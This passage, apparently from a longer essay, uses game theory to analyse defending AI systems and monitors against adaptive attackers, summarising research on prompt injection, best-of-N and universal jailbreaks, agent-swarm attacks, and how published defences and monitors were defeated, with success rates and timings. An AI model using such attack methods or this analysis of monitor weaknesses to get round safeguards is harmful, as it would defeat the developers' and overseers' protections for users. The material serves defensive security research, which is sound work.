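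Randomising saves that 1 only if the draw stays secret, since the average loss rises to 4 when the attacker always knows where the monitor is. In practice the secret may leak some of the time. Suppose the attacker learns the day's position with probability *r*, perhaps from a talkative employee, and otherwise knows only the probabilities. The company's expected loss from the minimax strategy is then

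4*r* + 2(1 − *r*) = 2 + 2*r*,

which is below 3 as long as *r* is below one-half. No other mixture does better in that range. The company should randomise if it can keep the draw secret more than half the time, and otherwise leave the monitor on the weights.

### Fixed models and Kerckhoffs's principle

Most AI models are much easier to observe than the monitor. Once a company has released a model, an attacker can keep sending it prompts to learn how it behaves. If the company publishes the weights, the attacker can run the model privately and calculate how each change to the input affects the output. Training two models and releasing one at random doesn't help, because the attacker can probe the one that was released. The company has to pick a model at random for each request, as with the mixtures of classifiers described earlier.

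Language models choose their words at random, but nobody set the probabilities to make an attacker indifferent between prompts. If one jailbreak works half the time and another never does, the attacker uses the first.

Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns everything about the system except the key. A filter that works only while attackers don't know how it works fails Kerckhoffs's principle. A mixed strategy satisfies it because the company can publish the probabilities, which are part of the design, and keep only the day's draw secret. The draw serves as the key, and the company can replace it every morning.

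In some models, both sides see everything. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) treats a jailbreak attempt as a conversation in which the defender commits to each reply and the attacker reads it before writing the next prompt. A jailbreak is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and any other ending is worth 0 to both. In one example, the defender deflects a suspicious role-play request with a safety tip, which allows the attacker a follow-up that an outright refusal would have prevented.

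The example shows the advantage of moving after the defender. But it is a game of perfect information, and a real defender doesn't know whether a user is an attacker. The payoffs also don't penalise needless refusals, so refusing every request is an optimal strategy for the defender in this game.

### Testing a defence in the wrong order

Researchers have often tested language-model defences on a fixed list of known attacks, as if the attacker had to move first. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reversed the order for 12 published defences. Some of these defend against jailbreaks and others against prompt injections. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document so that an AI agent reading it will obey them instead of its user. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12.

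Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of adaptive attack, which they designed against each defence after its developers had finalised it. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to find changes to a prompt that bring the attack closer to success. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that work. Search methods keep a pool of candidate attacks and ask a language model for variations on the best. The fourth kind was human red teaming, in an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work, and checked the successes by hand.

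| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95 for both |
| | RPO | 98 |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100 for both |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96 |
| A separate classifier that blocks attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90 for all three |
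| | PIGuard | 71 |
| A hidden test that attackers don't know about | MELON | 95 |
| | Data Sentinel | Above 80 |

The figure for Data Sentinel is how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task. MetaSecAlign had let through 2 per cent of fixed attacks, and the two simplest prompting defences as little as 1 per cent. The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them. On a smaller set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants between them succeeded in every scenario.

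MELON gives a rough estimate of how much a defender gains by keeping a design secret. This defence runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden instruction and compares its actions in the two runs. The search attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95 per cent when the attacker knew its full design. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but MELON no longer has that advantage because its design has been published in a paper.

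The two-asset game shows how a defence can do so well in one test and so badly in the other. Suppose the company tests its monitor against a list of past thefts, all of logs. Leaving the monitor on the logs then reduces its loss to 0, but an attacker who can adapt to this takes the weights, and the company loses 6. With a fixed list, the attacker has in effect committed to a strategy, and the company chooses the best response. By the minimax theorem, the best response to any fixed mixture of attacks loses at most the value of the game, which is 2 here, and no defence can hold an adaptive attacker below 2. A defence tuned to a fixed test can therefore look much better in that test than it would against an adaptive attacker, but never worse.

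Training on a fixed set of attacks has the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues contrast it with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, which generates new attacks against the current model at every training step.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break each defence, so their results don't show how much the attacks cost. In the notation of the previous section, they set the attack cost *k*(*a*) to zero. This assumption is sensible for a company whose model weights a government might want to steal, but too pessimistic for one whose attackers have little to gain. If getting past a filter takes $50 of computing and a successful attack earns the attacker $20, the filter deters the attack even though the attack would succeed every time. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider filters useful against unsophisticated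 attackers, but they object to calling a defence secure when a cluster of processors could break it in a day.

The automated search also received the filters' confidence scores, which many outsiders wouldn't have. Those scores can't explain all of the successes, because the human participants got past the filters hundreds of times with only limited feedback.

### Adaptive tests in 2026

Defences that depend on a model's judgement still do badly against adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against the defences that did best on fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on only 40 that were already known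 to be vulnerable.

Fixed rules outside the model have held up better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code checked each response before the user saw it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But a secret the developer already knows is much easier for a program to detect than a harmful instruction.

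*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's attempted actions against explicit rules. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An adaptive attack, designed to fool the language model that writes Progent's rules, succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time.

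This is weak evidence that Progent is secure. Narisetty and colleagues wrote the adaptive attack by hand, and they suspect that disguising it also made the agent less likely to obey it. They used one small model, and in one of the three areas they tested, no attack worked even without Progent. They also work for a company that builds this kind of defence, and their results are preliminary and not peer-reviewed. Progent also made the agent much less useful, cutting the share of tasks it completed under attack from 45 to 27 per cent. Still, there is good reason to expect more from explicit rules, because they satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle. A rule against paying new accounts blocks such a payment even if the attacker has read the rule.

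The most demanding of these tests is in Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used 16 cooperating AI agents to write prompt injections for 100 invented scenarios. The agents could see one another's best attempts and had up to 320 tries per scenario to make the defending model take a specific action unrelated to the user's request. Gemini 4 Argon was both the strongest attacker and the best defender against itself, resisting in 66 per cent of scenarios. Three leading open-weight models resisted in 1 per cent against the same attacker. The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external protections, so deployed systems may do better.

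They also varied what the attacker could see. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the defender resisted the first 150 tries.

| Defender | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks and sees the defender's reasoning | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, reasoning hidden | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61 | 73 | 34 |
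| Gemini 4 Argon | 92 | 100 | 87 |

Hiding a model's reasoning from attackers helped every defender, by 2 to 12 points, although a 2-point gain is only two scenarios. Switching to the stronger attacker lowered the defenders' scores by 8 to 39 points. Developers therefore have good reason to hide the reasoning, but a better attacker can more than cancel the benefit.

Prior knowledge also helped the stronger attacker less. Kurakin and colleagues gave some attackers a library of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the library reduced the defender's resistance from 91 to 73 per cent when the weaker model attacked, but only from 35 to 34 per cent when Argon did. Argon could apparently find most of the library's strategies on its own.

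### When the defender doesn't know whether anyone is watching

A defender who randomises may not know whether the attacker has studied her probabilities. If it has, she should play her Stackelberg strategy. If it hasn't, the two sides in effect move at the same time, and the usual recommendation is a Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues studied this problem because of two programs already in use, one for placing checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport and the other for assigning US air marshals to flights. Both assume that the attacker has watched long enough to learn the probabilities.

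Korzhyk and colleagues define a schedule as a set of targets that one guard can cover at once, such as an air marshal's outbound and return flights. They prove that if every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, and the attacker hits only one target, any Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy.

The proof shows that a Stackelberg strategy must keep the attacker's best payoff as low as possible, as a Nash strategy does in these games. If a Stackelberg strategy didn't, the defender could start from a strategy that does and reduce the coverage of the targets the attacker preferred under the Stackelberg strategy until they were just barely its best options again. These targets would still have more coverage than under the supposed Stackelberg strategy, so the defender would be better off, which is a contradiction. The condition on subsets matters because the defender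 has to be able to reduce the coverage of one target without changing the others.

When the condition holds, the defender can play her Stackelberg strategy without knowing whether the attacker can observe it, because the Nash equilibria of these games are interchangeable. In the reversed-value game, for example, the company watches the weights a third of the time in both the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria.

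Air marshals have to fly complete tours, so the condition fails for them, but this rarely seems to matter. For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy in fewer than 6 per cent of games, and in none once there were enough schedules.

The cost of running the defence, which their model leaves out, can matter more. When false alarms cost 7 a day in the monitoring game, the company's Nash strategy is to leave the monitor off, but its Stackelberg strategy is to run it on just over two-thirds of days, so the company does need to know whether the attacker is watching.

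The result also fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once. In an example adapted from Korzhyk and colleagues, a company has three assets and one monitor, and the attacker hits two of the assets.

| Asset | Company's loss if monitored | Company's loss if unmonitored | Attacker's gain if monitored | Attacker's gain if unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
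| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The attacker always attacks A, because it gains more from A than from either of the other assets, even when the monitor is on A. A failed attack on B does almost as much harm as a successful one, perhaps because customers leave when they hear about it.

If the attacker can't see the company's strategy, the monitor can't influence where the attacker goes. The monitor saves 2 on A and at most 1 anywhere else, so the company's Nash strategy is to keep it on A. The attacker hits A and B, and the company loses 10. If the attacker can see the strategy, the company should split the monitor's time almost equally between A and B, with slightly more on B. With an equal split, the attacker would expect 3 from B, the same as from C, so the extra time on B is enough to send the attacker to C. The company's loss falls to about 2.

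Now suppose the company splits the monitor's time but the attacker isn't watching and hits A and B anyway. The company loses 10.5, only 0.5 more than with its Nash strategy. It therefore risks 0.5 for the chance to save 8, and splitting is the better choice if the chance of being watched is above 1 in 17, or about 6 per cent. (The calculation assumes that an attacker who isn't watching expects the Nash strategy. One who guessed that the company was splitting its time would be less dangerous.)

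Korzhyk and colleagues propose including in the game the chance that the attacker observes the defender's strategy. They prove that if a Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy, it remains an equilibrium strategy whatever that chance is. Otherwise, the equilibrium strategy may be neither a Stackelberg nor a Nash strategy. In their randomly generated games, the Stackelberg and Nash strategies often differed when the attacker could hit two or three targets. This exception is likely to matter more for AI systems than for airports, because software can attack many targets at once.

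### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

The three main solution concepts require different knowledge of the payoffs.

| Strategy | What the defender has to know | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Her own losses | Nothing |
| Strong Stackelberg | Both sides' payoffs | Its own payoffs and the defender's probabilities |
| Nash | Both sides' payoffs | Both sides' payoffs |

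Korzhyk and colleagues consider the last requirement much harder to justify than the Stackelberg one, because an attacker can observe patrols more easily than it can learn how the defender values each target. In their single-target games, the defender can at least find her Nash strategy from the attacker's payoffs alone.

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's payoffs can list several possible types of attacker and give each a probability. This is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. Suppose the company with two assets faces the fraud ring from the reversed-value game with probability *s*, and otherwise a rival developer who values the weights at 6 and the logs at 3. Watching the weights two-thirds of the time loses 2 to either attacker. Watching them one-third of the time loses 1 to the fraud ring, if it breaks its tie by taking the logs, but 4 to the rival, which takes the weights. The average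 loss is then

*s* + 4(1 − *s*) = 4 − 3*s*,

which is below 2 only if *s* is above two-thirds. One of these two strategies is always optimal, so a company that is 60 per cent sure it faces the fraud ring should play exactly as if it knew nothing about the attacker. Finding out for certain would still be valuable. If the company could identify the attacker before setting the monitor, its average loss would fall from 2 to 1.4, so it should be willing to pay up to 0.6 per attack for that information.

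Larger Bayesian games are hard to solve. One method solves a linear programme for each possible reply by the attacker. With ten assets, this method takes ten programmes for one type of attacker but 100,000 for five types, because it has to cover every combination of their replies. Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2006 that the general problem is NP-hard, and Korzhyk and colleagues cite a later proof that no efficient method can guarantee even a good approximation unless P = NP.

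When the two sides move at the same time, Bayesian games usually also assume that the probabilities of the types are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, know that the other side knows them, and so on. David Ríos Insua and co-authors proposed adversarial risk analysis in 2009 to avoid this assumption. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a way for one decision-maker to express her own beliefs about the opponent's goals, resources and reasoning as probabilities. Nobody else has to share those beliefs. She uses them to forecast what the attacker will do and then chooses the defence with the lowest expected loss. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) explains that the method solves the problem for one side only and doesn't look for an equilibrium, which makes complex problems easier.

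Supporters of adversarial risk analysis argue that ordinary risk analysis ignores the attacker's strategic thinking, while game theory assumes too much shared knowledge. Game theory also tends to give overly conservative advice, according to *Insider threat modeling* (2019). In *Adversarial classification* (2018), Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues apply adversarial risk analysis to classifiers that fraudsters try to evade, a setting where they consider common knowledge unrealistic.

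To see how the advice can differ, suppose the company knows it faces the fraud ring, but the ring can't see the monitoring probabilities and must guess them. The company believes the ring's guess for the share of time the monitor spends on the weights is equally likely to be anything from 25 to 75 per cent. The ring targets the weights only if its guess is below one-third, which has a probability of 1/6. The company therefore expects to lose 2.5 with the monitor on the weights (5/6 × 3) and 1 with it on the logs (1/6 × 6), so it keeps the monitor on the logs.

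The expected loss of 1 is half what minimax guarantees. With the monitor on the logs, the company's expected loss is 6 times the probability of an attack on the weights, so it stays below 2 until that probability reaches one-third, twice the forecast. But the recommended defence is completely predictable. Against a fixed forecast, some pure strategy is always at least as good as any mixture, so the company has no reason to randomise under this analysis. If the ring discovers that the monitor never moves, it will take the weights every time, and the company will lose 6. An analyst who thinks the attacker might find out has to forecast how it would respond to each possible defence, including the mixed ones.

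## What changes when the attacker can try again?

The examples so far have mostly treated an attack as a single round, but most attackers of AI systems can try again. On its first attack, a fraud ring has to guess where the monitor is, but if it attacks every week, it will soon notice that the monitor never moves. Repetition affects the zero-sum model differently depending on whether the attacker keeps trying against a fixed defence until something works, the two sides adjust to each other's last move, or they expect to deal with each other for years and bargain accordingly.

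### When one success is enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

An attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99.3 per cent chance in 500. Cutting the success rate to 0.1 per cent reduces the chance over 500 attempts to 39 per cent, but an attacker who can make 5,000 attempts again has a 99.3 per cent chance.

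When an attacker can retry, the average success rate per attempt can rank two defences in the wrong order. Suppose one filter gives every attempt an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, while another always lets through the same 2 per cent of harmful requests and always blocks the rest. The first filter has the lower average success rate, but an attacker with 500 tries per request gets 99.3 per cent of the answers from it and 2 per cent from the second.

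The same thing happens in the two-asset game if a thief can take each asset only once and failed attempts carry no penalty. With the minimax strategy, each attempt on the weights succeeds with probability one-third, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 98 per cent. The company eventually loses both assets, for a total of 9. If it always monitors the weights, it loses only the logs, for a total of 3, although this was the worse choice in the single-round game, with a loss of 3 against 2. The contest is still zero-sum, but the payoffs have to cover the whole campaign instead of one attempt.

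Detection changes the arithmetic more than a modest fall in *q* does. Suppose each failed attempt leads to a permanent ban with probability *d*. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then

$$\frac{q}{q+d(1-q)}.$$

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and a 5 per cent chance of being detected, an attacker who is banned on detection has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding before the ban. Without detection, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. An attacker who can open new accounts needs about six on average, so the protection a ban gives depends on the price of an account. A limit of ten attempts a day keeps the attacker's chance of succeeding on the first day below 10 per cent and spreads 500 attempts over seven weeks, which gives the defender time to change the model. The attacker's costs now depend on the defence as well as the attack, so we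 can't treat them as separable costs, which would leave the game equivalent to a zero-sum one.

Developers use measures that can make an attacker's next attempt less likely to work after one fails. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined refusal training with account-level signals, monitoring and enforcement. For GPT-6 Astra, it improved how the safeguards use context from several conversations and trained the model to refuse more when the user has been flagged as high-risk.

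Without detection, retrying can be very cheap. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that in December 2026 the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts, at a median cost of $168. The network was built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* adds that it had no human defence team to shut the attacker out. If a better-protected network cut the success rate to one in a hundred, an attacker paying $168 per attempt would expect to spend about $16,800 to get in, provided nobody noticed the failed attempts.

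### How language models hold up under repeated attempts

In best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker makes many random variations of a request and keeps the first that works. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) compared successful and failed variations and found that the models could not distinguish between them, and that the variations had no significant relationship to the content of the request. Success therefore seems to depend more on chance than on the attacker's skill, and the defender has no obvious pattern to block.

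Some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose half of a set of harmful requests have a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt and the other half have a 0.01 per cent chance. The average is about 5 per cent, and applying the simple formula to that average gives a success rate of 99.4 per cent after 100 attempts. The true rate is about 50 per cent, because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded by then but only about 1 per cent of the hard ones have.

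Averaging over requests with many different success rates can produce a power law, in which the share of requests still unanswered falls by a constant factor each time the number of attempts doubles. Some researchers have used this pattern to extrapolate from a hundred attempts to a thousand. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the results follow a clean power law, and argues that the curve later switches to exponential growth because the test sets are limited in size. In a small set, the hardest few requests eventually determine the whole curve, so its far end may be a poor guide to results on a different set.

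Repeated attempts also have to produce different responses to help the attacker. Sending the same prompt 500 times to a model that always gives the same reply is no better than sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so almost every attempt produced a new response.

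The judge's errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as successes do. A judge that wrongly calls 1 per cent of harmless replies harmful will report at least one false success in 63 per cent of cases after 100 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests seemed to work 100 per cent of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50 per cent when a language model judged the answers, and 42 per cent in an informal manual review. Repetition probably does get past real safeguards, but perhaps half of the apparent effect here came from counting useless answers.

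### How long an expert needs

The effort needed for the first success is a better measure than the average success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than 7 hours on the second, where it required a new attack. Still, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

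Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that 1.8 million attempts on 22 models produced just over 62,000 harmful behaviours. If each behaviour took one successful attempt, about 97 per cent of attempts failed, but every model still broke. The average success rate alone would have made the models look safer.

Jailbreaking later models has taken similar lengths of time. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported in May 2026, and a fault in the deployed version kept AISI from verifying OpenAI's final fix. For GPT-5.6, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation. OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it, and AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones. "Within hours" is too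 imprecise to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5, so we can't tell from these results whether OpenAI's defences improved between the two models.

In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI reports running 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a universal attack cost about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about $58 for Grok 4.5. The search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so finding one for either model would cost more than $14,200. AISI's success against GPT-5.6 suggests that FAR.AI's search was limited by its toolkit, which combined publicly known techniques, though some of the weaknesses AISI found had also been fixed by the time FAR.AI ran its search.

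Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also reuse it for other requests, with little extra effort, until the developer fixes it.

### When both sides learn

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed defence, but in practice the developer patches the model and the attacker looks for another way in. Matching pennies is the simplest game in which these adjustments can repeat in a cycle. Each side picks heads or tails. The defender wins 1 from the attacker if the choices match, and the attacker wins 1 from the defender if they differ. At equilibrium both toss a fair coin, and the value of the game is 0.

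Suppose instead that each side plays the best response to the other's previous move, starting from heads and heads. The attacker switches to tails, the defender follows, the attacker goes back to heads, and the defender follows again. After four rounds both are back on heads. Each side has played heads half the time, as in equilibrium, but every move was predictable. An attacker who knows the defender copies the last move can win every round.

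A no-regret algorithm protects against this. Regret is the difference between the defender's average loss and what the best single fixed strategy would have lost against the same attacks. A no-regret algorithm makes this difference shrink to zero, or below, over time, whatever the opponent does. If both sides use one, their average strategies approach equilibrium. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire (1999) used this to prove the minimax theorem in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*. Let *p̄* and *q̄* be the average strategies, *L̄* the average loss, *v* the value, and *r_d* and *r_a* the two sides' average regrets. Then

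$$\max_q L(\bar p,q)=\bar L+r_a=\min_p L(p,\bar q)+r_d+r_a\le v+r_d+r_a.$$

The two equalities are the definitions of regret. The last step holds because no attacker strategy, including *q̄*, can guarantee more than *v*. So as the regrets go to zero, the defender's average strategy becomes a minimax strategy.

The inequality does not guarantee anything about the strategy in use on any particular day. The table shows matching pennies when each side uses multiplicative weights, a method that shifts probability towards whichever move would have done better. If the defender plays heads with probability *x* and the attacker with probability *y*, then after each round the defender multiplies her odds of heads by *e* to the power 2*y* − 1, and the attacker multiplies its odds of heads by *e* to the power 1 − 2*x*.

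| Round | Defender's chance of heads (%) | Attacker's chance of heads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 5 | 46 | 35 |
| 8 | 30 | 51 |
| 12 | 57 | 78 |
| 16 | 85 | 36 |

Over the first 15 rounds both averages are within 5 points of one-half, but the current strategies are moving further from it. James Bailey and Georgios Piliouras proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018) that strategies drift outward like this whenever the step size is fixed and the equilibrium mixes all the moves. The steps have to shrink over the rounds to guarantee vanishing regret against every opponent.

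A developer who alternates attack and patch usually releases the latest model, which corresponds to the last row of such a table. But the guarantee applies to the average, so the developer would have to pick one of all the past versions at random for each request. For the same reason, training may never reach the equilibrium that Self-RedTeam's safety theorem assumes. AdvGame averages the versions' parameters, but the resulting network does not necessarily behave like a random choice among the originals.

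An easier precaution is to keep old attacks in the test set. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also runs new rounds of automated attacks. This stops the simplest cycle, in which fixing a new weakness reopens an old one.

But many patches don't reopen old weaknesses. Cycling happens only when fixing one weakness worsens another, as when a monitor can't watch two places at once, or when a model trained to refuse fewer harmless requests answers more harmful ones. AISI may have kept succeeding against GPT-5.6 because there are very many possible attacks and each round of fixes removes a few. A defender in that position makes some progress in every round, even though the next attack still works.

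Learning is harder still if both sides have the wrong model of the game. Security researchers first mistook the 2017 NotPetya malware for ransomware, and many organisations responded as if it were, before it became clear that it was meant to destroy. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to motivate a zero-sum intrusion game in which the models a player considers may not include the true one. The attacker compromises servers one at a time and sees everything, while the defender sees only alerts. The defender can restore the servers, but doing so interrupts service.

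Each side updates its beliefs from what it observes and plans a few steps ahead. Hammar and colleagues prove that the beliefs converge to the best fit among the models considered, which may not be the truth. In tests on a replica of a network with 64 virtual servers, their method blocked a larger share of attacks than Snort, a widely used intrusion-detection system. But if every model the defender considers is wrong about what the attacker wants, more data will only make the defender more confident in the least wrong one.

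### Teaching the defender the wrong lesson

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning can choose its attacks to mislead her. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) examines earlier algorithms that tried various defences, watched how the attacker responded, and inferred its payoffs. It shows that an attacker who responds untruthfully normally leads such an algorithm to the minimax strategy, which the defender could have worked out without observing the attacker.

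In the reversed-value game, the fraud ring gains more by hiding its true values. If the company learns that the ring values the logs at 6 and the weights at 3, it watches the weights a third of the time. The ring takes the logs and gains 2, and the company loses 1. If the ring instead acts as if the weights were worth just under twice as much to it as the logs, the company watches the weights almost two-thirds of the time. The ring still takes the logs, as its pretended values imply, but it gains almost 4 and the company loses almost 2.

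A bigger lie would backfire. If the ring pretended to want the weights even more, the company would do best to let it attack them. The ring would then have to keep attacking the weights to maintain the pretence, and it would gain less than 1 per attack.

Deceiving the company lowers the ring's payoff during the learning period. When the company tests an even split, the ring would gain 3 on average by honestly attacking the logs, but to keep up the pretence it must attack the weights, which yields only 1.5. The ring gives up 1.5 per attack while the company is learning and gains about 2 per attack afterwards, so the deception is worthwhile if the ring expects at least three-quarters as many attacks after the learning period as during it.

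The paper's remedy is to commit to a policy that specifies a defence for each thing the defender might learn, chosen so that an attacker gains nothing by lying. Suppose the company knows that it faces either the fraud ring or the rival developer, who values the weights at 6 and the logs at 3. It could watch the weights a third of the time against an apparent fraud ring and 66 per cent of the time against an apparent rival. A real rival then slightly prefers the weights, so a ring posing as one has to take them too, and gains only 1.02 instead of the 2 it would get by telling the truth. Against a real rival, the company loses just 0.04 more than it would under minimax. But it has to keep monitoring the attacker's behaviour, because a ring that stops posing and takes the logs gains almost 4 until the company reacts.

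### Bargains, threats and bounties

Repeating a zero-sum game doesn't help either side if both know the payoffs, though repetition can sometimes help both sides in other games. Each side can secure the value of the game in every round by playing its equilibrium strategy, whatever has happened before. In the two-asset game, the defender can therefore keep its average loss to 2 per round, and the attacker won't accept less. Threats don't change this, because each side is already doing the other as much harm as it can guarantee.

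General-sum games are different. By the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give each of them more than the others can hold them down to. They do it by cooperating for as long as everyone cooperates and punishing anyone who stops. (The exact conditions vary between versions of the theorem.)

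A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, is an example. Suppose a researcher finds one jailbreak a month. Selling it to criminals earns her 1 and costs the company 6. If she reports it instead, the company can fix it and then decide whether to pay her 2. If they dealt with each other for only one month, the company would use the report without paying her, so a researcher who foresaw this would sell the jailbreak.

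If the relationship continues, the researcher can report every month until the company fails to pay, and sell from then on. Let *δ* be the weight the company puts on next month's losses relative to this month's. Paying every month costs the company 2/(1 − *δ*) in total, and refusing costs 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*) because the sales start next month. The company should therefore pay if *δ* is at least one-third. Any bounty between 1 and 6*δ* would be acceptable to both sides. If the researcher's gain from selling were 6, the same as the company's loss, no bounty would be.

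Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes one such bounty from OpenAI, which offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biology questions without triggering moderation. A bounty can't buy off an attacker whose goal is to cause harm, and it can't easily stop a researcher from selling the jailbreak elsewhere before reporting it.

Coordinated disclosure relies on the threat of publication instead of a payment. The finder tells the developer privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on adapting this practice to AI safeguards. The institute already shares its own findings with companies. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, who leads its red team, told the New York Times in *Inside the British lab hunting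 for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express). With open-weight models, the finder and developer have much less to bargain over, because the developer can't patch copies that other people are running.

The folk theorem is a weak guide to what will happen, because it allows so many outcomes. The company and the researcher could also settle into an equilibrium of mutual distrust, with no payments and no reports.

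### Spending a secret

Even in a zero-sum game, repetition matters if one side knows something the other doesn't. An attacker who has found an unknown vulnerability gains by using it, but each use may show the defender where it is. In studies for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much a player should use such a secret. The studies were later collected in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995).

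Suppose one of two systems, A or B, has a vulnerability. The attacker knows which one, but the defender thinks each is equally likely. Each day the attacker targets one system and the defender protects one. The attacker gains 1 if it targets the vulnerable system while the defender protects the other, and nothing otherwise. The defender sees which system the attacker targeted, but not whether the attack succeeded.

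An attacker who always targets the vulnerable system gains 1/2 on the first day. The defender then protects that system from then on, and the attacker gains nothing more. If the attacker picks a system by coin flip each day, it wastes half its attempts on the secure one, but its choices don't reveal which system is vulnerable. It gains 1/4 a day indefinitely, so its total is higher if the game lasts more than two days.

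Let *π* be the defender's probability that the vulnerability is in A, and let *u*(*π*) be the value of the one-day game if the attacker ignores its secret. In this example, *u*(*π*) = *π*(1 − *π*). Aumann and Maschler proved the general result that the long-run value per round is cav *u*(*π*), where cav *u* is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below *u*. If *u* is already concave, as here, the attacker should act as if it knew nothing. If *u* is convex, it should use its knowledge freely. In other cases, it should often reveal part of the secret by choosing its moves with probabilities that depend on what it knows.

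The patient attacker does so well here because the defender can't see which attempts succeed. A visible theft would reveal the vulnerability even if the attacker had chosen the target at random. Better detection therefore forces the attacker to use the vulnerability sooner. An attacker with a jailbreak for an open-weight model has little reason to hold back, because the developer can't act on what it learns.

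### When nobody knows who is in control

In some contests, the defender can't tell whether an attack has already succeeded. Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels and colleagues (2013) model this in *FlipIt*, where two players compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment, but neither finds out who was in control until its own next move. Each player's payoff is the share of time it has control minus a penalty for its moves.

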